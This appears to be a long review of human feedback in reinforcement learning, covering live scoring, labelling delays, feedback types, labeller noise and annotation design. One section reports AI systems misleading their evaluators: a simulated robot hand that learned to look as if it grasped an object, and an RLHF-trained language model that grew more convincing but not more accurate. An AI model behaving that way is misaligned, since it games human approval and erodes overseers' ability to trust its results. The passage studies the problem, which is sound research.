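Whether people give feedback can also depend on how they feel and how well the agent is learning. Most of the people who taught Knox and Stone's Tetris agents stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. Others may stop because they are tired or disappointed. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that people may lose motivation if an agent learns too slowly. Their simulated labeller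 has a setting for how often it gives feedback, but it doesn't simulate this loss of motivation.

When a labeller gives no feedback, a program can't distinguish satisfaction from absence. TAMER therefore learns nothing from silence, which is safe but wastes information whenever silence means approval. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues studied whether an agent's behaviour could encourage people to give more and better feedback.

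### Fifty people giving live scores

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of live feedback from people. Fifty adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm each gave ten minutes of feedback. They showed how well the agent was doing by moving a mouse over a window instead of pressing keys, and this produced a score at every step. The program added these scores to the task's own reward. The three tasks were a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the agent chased another player.

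A continuous stream of scores makes delay simpler to handle, because the program can shift the whole stream back by a fixed amount. In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues shifted it by two seconds for Bowling and one second for the other tasks. On the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and it reached that algorithm's level in half the training time. Its advantage in Bowling was slight.

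GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 50%, but this comparison is weaker evidence about live scores. That version did not use the task's own reward, and on the maze tasks it gave credit only to steps between 0.2 and 1 second before a signal. If people typically took about a second to respond, as Zhang and colleagues assumed for GUIDE, many signals would have referred to steps outside this window.

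The fixed delays came from preliminary trials in which the authors gave the feedback themselves. Other people may be slower or faster, and participants with quicker reflexes tended to train better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quick responses match the actions better. If so, the slower participants may have judged just as well, but the program credited their scores to the wrong moments. To help settle this, researchers could use the recordings to try several delays for each person and keep the one that makes that person's scores easiest to predict from the agent's behaviour.

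Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on feedback from a program, which rewarded exploration until the target came into view and then rewarded getting closer. They regard this feedback as an upper limit for human feedback because it has no noise or delay. Agents trained by the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests came closer to this limit than agents trained by all 50 people did on average.

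During the ten-minute session, a model learned to predict the person's scores. The agent then trained for another ten minutes on the model's scores instead of the person's. Zhang and colleagues checked the model by showing examples of its predictions on new runs, but they did not measure how much the predictions contributed to the agent's later progress.

### Turning scores into comparisons

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used the same 50 people's recordings to build a better replacement for the absent labeller. They found nearly identical clips from different times in a session that had received very different scores. They think people's standards change as the agent learns. Somebody may reward the agent for exploring at first, then penalise the same behaviour once the agent should be heading for the treasure. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that people raise their standards this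 way, but did not test it.

The scores were inconsistent, but the recordings don't establish why. If the one-second shift is wrong for a particular person, similar clips would also get different scores, because each score would belong to what happened just before or after the clip. The clips are also only three images long, so the labeller may have been reacting to something earlier. If changing standards are the cause, scores for similar clips should move mostly in one direction over the session, but Ji and Chen did not test this.

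Their remedy is to compare each score only with others given at nearly the same time. The program takes ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and compares every pair. The clip with the higher score wins, but scores that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie. The program then moves forward one clip and repeats. A reward model learns from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula.

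Suppose a labeller's standards rise steadily, so that the same behaviour scores 0.5 points lower at the end of ten minutes than at the start. A model trained on the raw scores is then given different scores for identical clips. Between clips scored five seconds apart, the drift is only about 0.004 points, far below the 0.1 points that separate a tie from a preference on a scale from −1 to 1. Ten minutes of scores for 1,200 clips also yield about 10,750 different comparisons, although these all reuse the same 1,200 judgements.

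This removes slow drift but not reaction delay. If the assumed delay is off by half a second, every score is matched to the clip next to the one it was meant for, and comparisons between neighbouring clips are the most likely to be wrong.

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the participants' comparisons. Ji and Chen first train a separate reward model on each person's comparisons. All 50 models then vote on every pair, and the first clip's share of the votes becomes the label, with a tie counting as half a vote. If 35 models prefer the first clip, 10 prefer the second and 5 call a tie, the label is 0.75. Ji and Chen then train a final reward model on these labels. Keeping the share worked better than recording only which clip won.

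| Method | Feedback from the 15 with the best test scores | Feedback from all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One person's comparisons | Better than GUIDE on all three tasks | Slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure |
| Votes of 50 models | Best on all three tasks | Best on all three tasks |

Ji and Chen show these gains as learning curves, without percentages. On both maze tasks, voting also beat the program's feedback that Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit. Timely, noise-free feedback from a program is therefore not always the best an agent can get, at least when the program's rule is only a rough guide to the task.

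However, voting uses more than eight hours of feedback from 50 people, whereas GUIDE uses ten minutes from one person. Some of the gain must come from the extra data, but probably not all of it, because a single model trained on everyone's comparisons did worse than voting on the maze tasks. Ji and Chen also collected no new feedback, so the participants never responded to agents trained with the new method.

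### When the policy has moved on

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, labelling and training ran at the same time, so the policy kept learning while its clips were waiting to be labelled. The researchers wanted many labels early and fewer later. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the planned labelling rate then fell to half its initial value after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million.

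The oracle's answers arrived exactly on this schedule because the program supplied them at once. The contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and could start ten minutes early or late. The server also sometimes had no clips ready for them. One contractor's departure from the schedule caused the irregular progress on Hopper mentioned earlier.

Gaps in labelling can harm training in two ways. During a gap, the policy trains against a reward model that nobody is correcting. If the labeller then catches up by answering hundreds of queries at once, the clips show much the same behaviour because they all come from nearly the same policy. Christiano and colleagues suggest uneven labelling as one reason human labels did slightly worse than synthetic ones on most Atari games, along with mistakes and disagreements between contractors. Part of the difference between human and synthetic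 feedback may therefore come from when the contractors worked rather than how well they judged the clips. Researchers could check this by recording when each human label arrives, then training another agent on an oracle's labels delivered at the same times.

Late labels remain correct. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, that is still true a week later. But the reward model becomes outdated, because it was trained on earlier behaviour and the policy has since changed. Suppose labellers have compared chatbot answers of between 50 and 200 words and usually preferred the longer one because it covered more. The reward model may learn to add a point for every 50 words. The policy then starts writing 600-word answers, which score 8 points more than 200-word answers. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that people will prefer the longer answer more than 99.9% of the time, though nobody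 has judged an answer of that length.

A few hundred comparisons that include the new, longer answers would probably correct this mistake, but another 10,000 comparisons of short answers would not. The age of a label therefore matters less than how much the policy has changed since the label was collected. The penalty for diverging from the starting model slows this change, so a reward model stays usable for longer.

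None of the B-Pref labellers answers late, although delays would be easy to simulate. A program could hold back each of the oracle's answers until the policy had trained for a set number of steps. Running several algorithms with short and long delays would show which of them depend on prompt answers.

### Collecting labels in batches

Developers of language models can't pause training for a person to answer each query, because comparing two long answers may take minutes. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training in their 2019 experiments, but found that this complicated the software and made label quality harder to control. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead. Developers pause training to collect many comparisons of the current model's answers, then resume the usual cycle.

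Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described such a cycle in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which they trained new reward models and policies about once a week. Researchers at Meta also collected labels in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023). They warned that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when a new policy's answers differ from the answers in its training data, so they gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training.

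Irregular feedback is mostly harmless when developers collect it in batches. The policy doesn't change while people are labelling, so someone who answers 500 queries on Friday afternoon contributes as much as someone who answers 100 each weekday. Developers can also check a batch and remove careless work before it affects the policy.

But each policy still trains against a reward model fitted to earlier policies' answers. A shorter cycle reduces this mismatch but requires more rounds of label collection and training. After the last batch, the final policy gets no new labels to correct whatever it learns next, like Metcalf and colleagues' walkers after step 190,000.

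## Why are some kinds of feedback harder to give than others?

An oracle labeller can compare two clips, rate one or rank ten equally easily, because it works out every answer by adding up known rewards. For people, the form of the question affects how long they take to answer and how likely they are to be wrong. The material also affects difficulty, since some pairs of clips look the same to anyone watching and some chatbot answers contain mistakes that few readers notice.

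### What each type asks for

| Feedback type | What the person does | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips | Which is better, but not by how much |
| Rating | Places one clip on a scale | Roughly how good it is, if the person uses the scale consistently |
| Ranking | Puts several clips in order | Which is better in every pair among them |
| Scaled preference | Moves a slider towards the better of two clips | Which is better and how strongly the person feels |
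| Demonstration | Performs the task | A complete example of what the person wants |
| Correction | Changes part of what the agent did | A better alternative to one particular behaviour |

Comparing two clips requires no fixed standard, so researchers usually regard comparisons as the easiest type of feedback to give. But as Kharyal and colleagues point out, if both clips are terrible, a labeller can at most call them equal, which gives the learner no information that both were bad. A rating can convey that, but only if the labeller uses the scale consistently over time. Demonstrations and corrections also require skill at the task. For example, most people can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot, but very few could control its joints to perform one.

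The more possible answers a question has, the more information each answer can convey. A comparison without ties carries at most one bit, a rating on a ten-point scale at most 3.3 bits, and an ordering of four clips at most 4.6. People rarely reach these limits. Someone who uses only three of the ten points conveys at most 1.6 bits per rating, and less if some ratings are mistakes.

### One formula for every type

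To learn from several types at once, an algorithm needs to express them in common terms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The person tends to choose options that lead to high reward, but not always. If each option c stands for a behaviour with return r(c), then

P(person chooses c) = exp(β r(c)) / sum of exp(β r(c′)) over all options c′,

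where β is the rationality constant from B-Pref. With two clips as the options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In a demonstration, the options are all the behaviours that the person could have shown. When somebody switches a robot off, there are two options, letting it carry on or stopping it where it is, so the learner can treat the button press as a comparison between them.

Some options aren't behaviours, so the formula also needs a rule for translating them into behaviours. For example, if a person pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, the rule might translate the push into the arm's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position.

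Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that the rug is bad but nothing about the goal. The robot learns more from a demonstration of the same path, because the person could have gone somewhere else entirely. A correction to the robot's path falls in between. It rules out many other small changes, but all of them would have ended at the goal, so the robot still doesn't learn whether the goal matters.

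The extra information in a demonstration depends on the learner being right about what else the person could have done. Suppose a person steers a robot with a joystick that can't make tight turns, so they take a wide path around a table. A learner that assumes tight turns were possible will conclude that the person wants the robot to keep well away from tables. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person chooses between two options shown on the screen.

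### Some types are noisier than others

Many algorithms use the same β for every type of feedback, often by leaving it out, which sets it to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should measure β separately for each type, because a person may answer comparisons reliably but give clumsy demonstrations.

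Ghosal and colleagues' method starts with a calibration phase, in which they tell a person what reward to aim for, collect 20 answers of one type, and find the β that makes those answers most likely. The learner then uses this β to infer an unknown reward from the person's feedback. The researchers tested the method on comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops in simulated grid worlds, and ran a study with people. When the simulated feedback was very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than a β of 1 and about as well as the true value. Fitting β also helped when the simulated labellers had systematic biases that the formula doesn't describe.

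Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Suppose a labeller mistakenly picks a clip that is 2 points worse than the other. Under the true reward function, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.27 if β is 0.5, but only 0.0025 if β is 3. A learner that assumes the higher value will treat a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward function. If β is too low, the learner only learns more slowly.

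Ghosal and colleagues also found that which type of feedback is most informative depends on how noisy the person is. Demonstrations taught the learner more when β was high, but comparisons taught it more when β was low, even when β was the same for both types. An example with one route that has a return of 4 and nine that have a return of 2 suggests why. When β is 1, a person comparing the best route with one of the others picks it 88% of the time, but a person demonstrating a route takes the best one only 45% of the time, because there are nine worse routes to choose from. When β is 3, the demonstrator takes the best route 98% of the time, and one demonstration is then evidence against all nine alternatives. The finding challenges the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, at least for people who find the task hard to perform.

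The calibration phase has practical drawbacks, because people have to pursue a reward somebody else chose and may be more or less careful than when they express their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues say they used calibration for simplicity, and that β could instead be estimated alongside the unknown reward. In that case, the overall level of β can't be separated from the scale of the rewards, for the reason given in the first section. But when one person gives both comparisons and demonstrations, the learner can still estimate which is noisier.

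### Counting labels and counting minutes

If a comparison takes 12 seconds and a rating takes 5, a person can give 50 comparisons or 120 ratings in ten minutes. These times are illustrative, but a gap of this kind is plausible because a comparison involves watching two clips.

Suppose one method reaches the target performance with 60 comparisons and another needs 100 ratings. The first method would look better on a chart of performance against the number of labels. But a person would need 12 minutes to make the comparisons and only a little over 8 to give the ratings. A test with synthetic feedback can't show this difference in time.

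Speed alone is also misleading, because quick answers may contain more mistakes. Suppose a researcher shortens the clips, which cuts the time per comparison from 12 seconds to 8 but raises the share of randomly reversed answers from 10% to 20%. Ten minutes now yields 75 comparisons instead of 50. But those 75 are equivalent to only about 27 error-free comparisons by the rule for random reversals given earlier, whereas the original 50 were equivalent to 32.

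A few studies have measured what feedback people are willing and able to give. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Guan and colleagues, who asked people to mark the important parts of an image as well as judge the behaviour. This took little extra effort, and the agent needed fewer labels. They also cite Bignold and colleagues, whose participants could either evaluate an agent's actions or advise it what to do. Those who gave advice provided more and better feedback per episode and kept going for longer, even though giving advice sounds harder.

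### Six types in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the broadest comparisons so far, testing six types of simulated feedback on ten control tasks. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar situations and actions) and descriptive preferences (comparisons between two such groups).

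The program derived all six kinds of feedback from the tasks' own rewards or from agents already trained on them. It rated clips by sorting them into ten equal bands of return, and it compared pairs of clips, leaving out those with very similar returns. It took demonstrations from the best trained agents and made corrections by replacing a clip with a better one from such an agent. For descriptions, it grouped similar situations and actions and gave each group its average reward. Each dataset contained either 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps or 10,000 groups.

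Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did better on a swimming task. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons on many tasks, and Metz and colleagues argue that this challenges the usual assumption that comparisons are best. Descriptions also remained effective when the researchers added noise. Averaging the reward models from all six types matched the best single type on a running task but did no better than average on a walking task.

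These results show that each type can contain enough information to train an agent and that standard algorithms can extract it, which is useful to know before paying for a human study. They can't show which type a project should collect, because the simulation gives every type the same number of examples, regardless of how long a person would take to provide them. At 12 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 33 hours, while 10,000 demonstrations would take about 167 hours if each took a minute.

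The simulated labeller also does things that people can't. To give a description in this form, a person would have to look at a typical combination of joint angles, speeds and motor forces and give it a numerical score. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult. The simulated labeller also skips the closest comparisons, which people find hardest, and adds a similar amount of noise to every type of feedback. If Ghosal and colleagues are right that noise differs between types, the ranking could change once the simulation uses a separate human error rate for each type. Metz and colleagues recommend measuring those rates in experiments with people.

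### What people say about the effort

In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the older rating method, White and colleagues asked people to try both ratings and comparisons. Participants reported how successful they had been with each, how hard they had worked and how stressed or discouraged they had felt, then said which type was more mentally demanding. According to Kharyal and colleagues, participants found ratings less effort and felt more successful with them. This goes against the usual view that comparisons are easier, although the finding comes from clips of robots. Comparing two short chatbot answers may be easier than comparing clips, because the answers fit side by side on a screen.

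Kharyal and colleagues measured workload with a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The eight participants gave 100 ratings per task and then answered the questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 |
| Physical demand | 1.57 |
| Feeling hurried | 1.71 |
| Effort | 2.29 |
| Feeling insecure | 1.29 |
| Success (higher is better) | 4.86 |
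| Overall workload | 2.05 |

The overall figure averages the six answers after reversing the success score, so that 4.86 counts as 3.14. Participants' doubts about how well they had done therefore contributed most to the workload, although they found rating easy. The study suggests that giving 100 ratings is bearable, but it had no group that gave comparisons, so it can't show whether 100 ratings are easier than 100 comparisons.

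Sliders seem to be a little harder to use than simple choices but better for learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared a slider with a choice between the first option, the second and "about equal". In two online studies, reward functions learned from slider answers were better at predicting answers that the researchers had held back. Participants found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, but the researchers thought the gain in learning was worth it. Sliders also bring back the problem of personal standards. One person may push the slider to the end for any clear preference, while another saves the end for cases where one option is disastrous, so the learner has to model how each person uses it.

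Different types of feedback can also lead to different conclusions about the same material. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and rankings of language-model responses, and the two implied conflicting preferences about 60% of the time. Models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when judges compared responses, but not when judges rated them.

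Even careful people can be expected to give ratings and comparisons that sometimes conflict. Two answers may both deserve a 5 out of 7 when read separately, though one is clearly better when they are read side by side. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in which ratings and comparisons favour different actions. One kind of action always looks worth 1 point. Another is worth 10, but people recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise give it 0. The first therefore wins 60% of comparisons, even though the second has a higher average rating, 4 points to 1. Collecting more comparisons would not resolve the conflict, because they record how often one option looks better but not how much better it looks.

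### Who decides when to answer

A labeller may also find it harder to give useful feedback when someone else chooses the timing. In a virtual reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, participants sorted crates in a workshop while a robot carried the crates back and forth, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants gave a thumbs up or down for whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. This question appeared after every third delivery for 21 people, while the other 23 opened it whenever they wanted.

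| | Question appeared automatically | Participant opened the question |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of thumbs up | 93% | 78% |

The automatic questions produced nearly twice as many answers, with no clear difference in mental workload or time per answer. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. But feedback that people had chosen to give reflected those feelings much better than feedback given on request. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people asked at a fixed moment judge what the robot has just done, even if the robot frightened them a minute earlier.

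The automatic question also tended to come just after the robot had finished a delivery, which may have made people more generous. And because the robots always stopped before a collision, the distance could always be considered "enough". The estimated difference between the groups is 1.0, but this is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9. No robot learned from the feedback, so we don't yet know whether five well-timed answers would train a better policy than nine badly timed ones. Coroiu and colleagues also left out four people who gave no feedback, although letting people decide when to speak carries an obvious risk that some will say nothing.

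### Clips that look the same

Even an easy type of question becomes hard when the options are nearly identical. Hejna and Sadigh encountered this problem in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) when they moved from simulated labels to real ones. Their method first trains a reward model on ten earlier tasks so it can learn a new one from about a twentieth of the labels PEBBLE used. Like Christiano and colleagues, they chose the pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most.

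These pairs often looked identical to people. The copies of the reward model could disagree about a slight difference in a robot's joint positions that nobody would notice in a video. An oracle's answer to such a query is valuable because it is correct and settles the disagreement, but a person can only guess. In Hejna and Sadigh's simulations, choosing queries by disagreement helped on some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. The simulated labeller had access to every joint angle, so those gains are weak evidence of how much the method would help with people.

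Hejna and Sadigh responded by letting people skip queries, choosing more of the pairs at random, and training the policy for longer between rounds of questions. On the robot-arm tasks, people found their method's queries easier than PEBBLE's, probably because the prepared reward model led the arm to touch and move objects early on. It is easier to tell an arm that pushes a door from one that misses it than to tell apart two arms waving in the air.

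### Mistakes that labellers can't see

A clip that looks good but isn't causes a worse problem than two clips that look identical, because the labeller doesn't realise that the question is hard. Kaufmann and colleagues recount a case that Amodei, Christiano and Ray described in 2017, in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging flat video of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object without touching it. The labellers couldn't judge depth, so they rewarded the hand as if it had succeeded.

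The usual checks would not have caught this, because even rested, attentive labellers would have seen the same illusion and agreed with themselves and with one another. The resulting error is systematic, but it differs from a fixed bias, such as a liking for long strides, because training finds behaviour that causes it. Once any clip earns approval by looking right, the policy produces more like it.

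Written answers can be deceptive in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by about 18 points on programming problems.

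Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and evaluators accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 65%. If training raises the acceptance of wrong answers to 64% and changes nothing else, the developer sees approval improve by 12 points, to 77%, even though the model is no more accurate than before.

More time would probably help, but not enough. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish between lacking information and being unable to evaluate it. Developers can supply missing information, for instance by adding a second camera in the robot hand example. But better labelling conditions won't be sufficient when people have all the information and still can't evaluate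 it, which they regard as a fundamental limit of RLHF.

An oracle labeller can't be fooled in either way. It reads the hand's position from the simulator, so a hand that is only in front of the object earns nothing. An experiment with an oracle can therefore hide a failure that would appear once people did the labelling. But researchers could build a labeller with a restricted view. In the grasping task, a program could judge the hand by its position in the flat image, and the researchers could then score the trained agent by the hand's position in three dimensions. The gap between the program's score and the researchers' score would measure how far the agent had learned to exploit the restricted view. This test would still miss the illusions that people fall for but the researchers hadn't thought of.

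### Choosing easier queries

If algorithms choose queries that people can't answer, one remedy is to include the person's likely uncertainty in the choice. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues found that people got easier queries from a rule called information gain than from an older rule called volume removal. Volume removal looks for queries that should rule out many candidate reward functions. Information gain also considers how sure the person will be:

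information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty.

Both terms are measured in bits. An answer with two equally likely outcomes has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an uncertainty of 0. Suppose the learner considers two reward functions equally likely. In each row of the table, the two functions either make opposite predictions or both give even odds, so the learner's own uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit.

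| Query | Chance of choosing A under each function | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good clips | 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mild disagreement | 70% and 30% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Sharp disagreement | 95% and 5% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Sharp disagreement, but the clips look alike | 59% and 41% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The rule rejects the first query because the person would be equally likely to give either answer, whichever function is right. It favors the third because the person should have a clear opinion that the learner can't yet predict.

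The last row shows where the rule can fail. It assumes that the person notices the difference between the clips only one time in five and otherwise guesses, so the learner gains less information from this query than from the mild disagreement. But a standard model of the labeller calculates the person's uncertainty from the rewards alone. It can't distinguish this query from the one in the third row, so an algorithm using it would choose this query first. Hejna and Sadigh's identical-looking pairs were queries of this kind. To avoid them, the algorithm also needs an estimate of how different two clips look to a person. That estimate could come from the queries that earlier labellers skipped.

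If the algorithm keeps queries easy by avoiding all close pairs, the reward model learns little about small differences. This probably happened when Metcalf and colleagues kept only the pairs on which people agreed. The aim is to avoid pairs that look alike but keep those that look different and are nearly equal in quality.

### Timing the answers

Kaufmann and colleagues list response time among the signals that people give without extra effort. People tend to answer quickly when they strongly prefer one clip, so researchers could use response time to estimate the strength of a preference instead of asking for it on a slider.

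Psychologists often describe such decisions with a drift-diffusion model. The person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance in favour of one of them reaches a threshold. If g is the difference in value between the options, in the units of the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts the same choices as that formula. It also predicts how long they take:

average time = T₀ × (2/g) × tanh(g/2),

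where T₀ is the average time for two equally good options and tanh is a function that levels off at 1 as g grows.

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time, as a share of T₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

For weak preferences, choices are more useful than response times. Doubling the difference from 0.5 to 1 makes people noticeably more likely to pick the better option but barely changes how long they take. Response times are more useful when preferences are strong. People almost always pick the better option whether the difference is 4 or 8, so a learner would need a great many choices to tell the two apart, but the average response time at 8 is half that at 4. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, from 2024, uses this relationship to estimate preferences from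 choices and times together. In simulations based on three datasets of human decisions, its method learned faster than methods that used choices alone.

Choices between clips or chatbot answers are harder to time than the simple decisions for which psychologists developed the model. The formula covers only the time spent deciding, so researchers have to subtract the time spent watching or reading. If someone takes 40 seconds to read two answers and 2 seconds to choose between them, a small error in the estimated reading time will hide any difference in decision time. Response times also fall with practice, and an interruption such as a phone call can make a strong preference look weak. In the study of Setswana tweets by Abdulmumin and colleagues, the students spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about, so the expected pattern may not appear in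 some tasks.

Careless labelling is a greater danger. A labeller who presses "left" without looking will answer very quickly, so the model would assign those answers the strongest preferences in the dataset. Before using response times to weight labels, researchers would need to check that fast answers are consistent, for example by repeating some queries with the options swapped.

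## How should human feedback be collected, and how should methods be tested on people?

Researchers who collect feedback online usually discard some of it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) collected 972 comparisons of chatbot answers, not counting repeats, from people recruited through the research platform Prolific. It excluded 151 of these comparisons because a pair was incomplete, the participant had failed an attention check, or their behaviour looked otherwise abnormal.

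Other studies have lost much more of their data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked 41 crowd workers whether "they" referred to one person or several, and kept the answers of only 18. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared ChatGPT's answers with doctors' answers. Its participants had to pass an attention check, remember who had supposedly written the answer, and summarise the patient's question accurately.

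| Study | Collected | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 972 judgements | 821 | 16% |
| *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* | 2,484 participants | 1,454 | 41% |
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | 41 crowd workers | 18 | 56% |

Researchers usually have to pay for the work they discard, too. In the pronoun study, this raised the cost of 100 usable examples from a nominal $40.98 to $93.33.

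### Instructions, practice and contact

Kaufmann and colleagues report that written guidelines generally improve labels, but warn that the examples in them can strongly anchor labellers' judgements. If the longer answer is better in all ten practice pairs, for instance, labellers may conclude that they should reward length. Practice items should therefore include cases where the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer.

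Kraus and Kroll recommend one or more practice rounds in which labellers can ask questions, and a small pilot study before the main one. Companies do something similar on a larger scale. According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data lasts about six weeks, and even a small one costs around $500,000. The first weeks are partly for refining the instructions, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

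Researchers can also correct misunderstandings while labellers work, either in person or by chat. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no RLHF study that had compared supervised with remote labelling, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Contact also gives labellers hints about what the researchers want. These hints help when the researchers have a definite goal, such as a backflip, but are a problem when the researchers want to learn what people prefer.

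### Crowd workers or experts?

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* also tried local students, who cost $68.75 per 100 examples, more than the crowd workers' nominal price but less than their real one. The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who called themselves experts in English, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a larger test, in which 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from earlier political and social research. The workers agreed with the original human coders less often than language models did. Some of the gap may reflect inexperience, because the workers had only 20 texts on which to learn a set of definitions.

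Experts can disagree with each other, as three psychiatrists did in a study by Jafari and colleagues. Whether to hire experts should depend on the question. Checking a legal answer requires a lawyer, but a lawyer's taste in jokes is no more likely than anyone else's to match the public's. Researchers can test people for relevant skill before hiring them, but a test that rewards agreement with the researchers will also screen out people with different tastes.

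### Attention checks

An attention check is a question with an obvious answer, such as a comparison between a robot that walks and one that lies on the floor. A single check is a poor filter, and even three checks can misclassify people. If careful labellers fail 5% of checks, researchers who exclude anyone who fails at least one of three will lose about 14% of them. Someone who guesses between two options will still pass all three 12.5% of the time.

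More checks and a lower pass mark work better. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, about 99% of careful labellers pass, and only 5% of guessers do. Spreading the checks through the session also catches people who start well and then lose interest.

Passing an attention check shows only that a person was paying enough attention to answer easy questions, not that they read two long answers closely enough to find the better one. Researchers should also fix their exclusion rules before they see any results, and report the findings with and without the excluded people. Otherwise, they could use a category such as "abnormal behaviour" to remove inconvenient labels.

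### Ties, skips and breaks

Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that labels become less noisy when people can decline comparisons they can't answer. Forced choices also make people look less reliable than they are. If a labeller finds 20% of pairs exactly equal and has stable preferences on the rest, then without a tie button they will repeat only 90% of their choices when shown the same pairs again, even though they have made no mistakes.

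Lambert describes a common five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work on language models that has no tie. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a simple choice before they trained the reward model, so they discarded the information they had collected about the strength of preferences.

"Equal" and "can't tell" should be separate buttons, because the reward model trains on ties but not on declined comparisons. For long sessions, Kraus and Kroll suggest dividing the work into small chunks. The evidence on fatigue is too thin to show how long a chunk should be, but breaks have little downside.

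### Order, layout and wording

The way a screen presents a question can change the answer. The best evidence comes from labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) followed this up with 917 people and 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the labelling task, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

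| Version | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

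The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two versions, people applied each label less often when it came in the second half of the task. They may have been tired, or the first half may have changed their standards.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each version. Training on the single-screen labels gave the lowest accuracy at detecting offensive language, 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other versions. The choice of screen affected the models' accuracy less than it affected the labels, although the models also disagreed about individual tweets. Some of that disagreement is unrelated to the screen, because two groups using the same version would also have produced somewhat different labels. Kern and colleagues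 could have measured this by having a sixth group repeat one of the versions.

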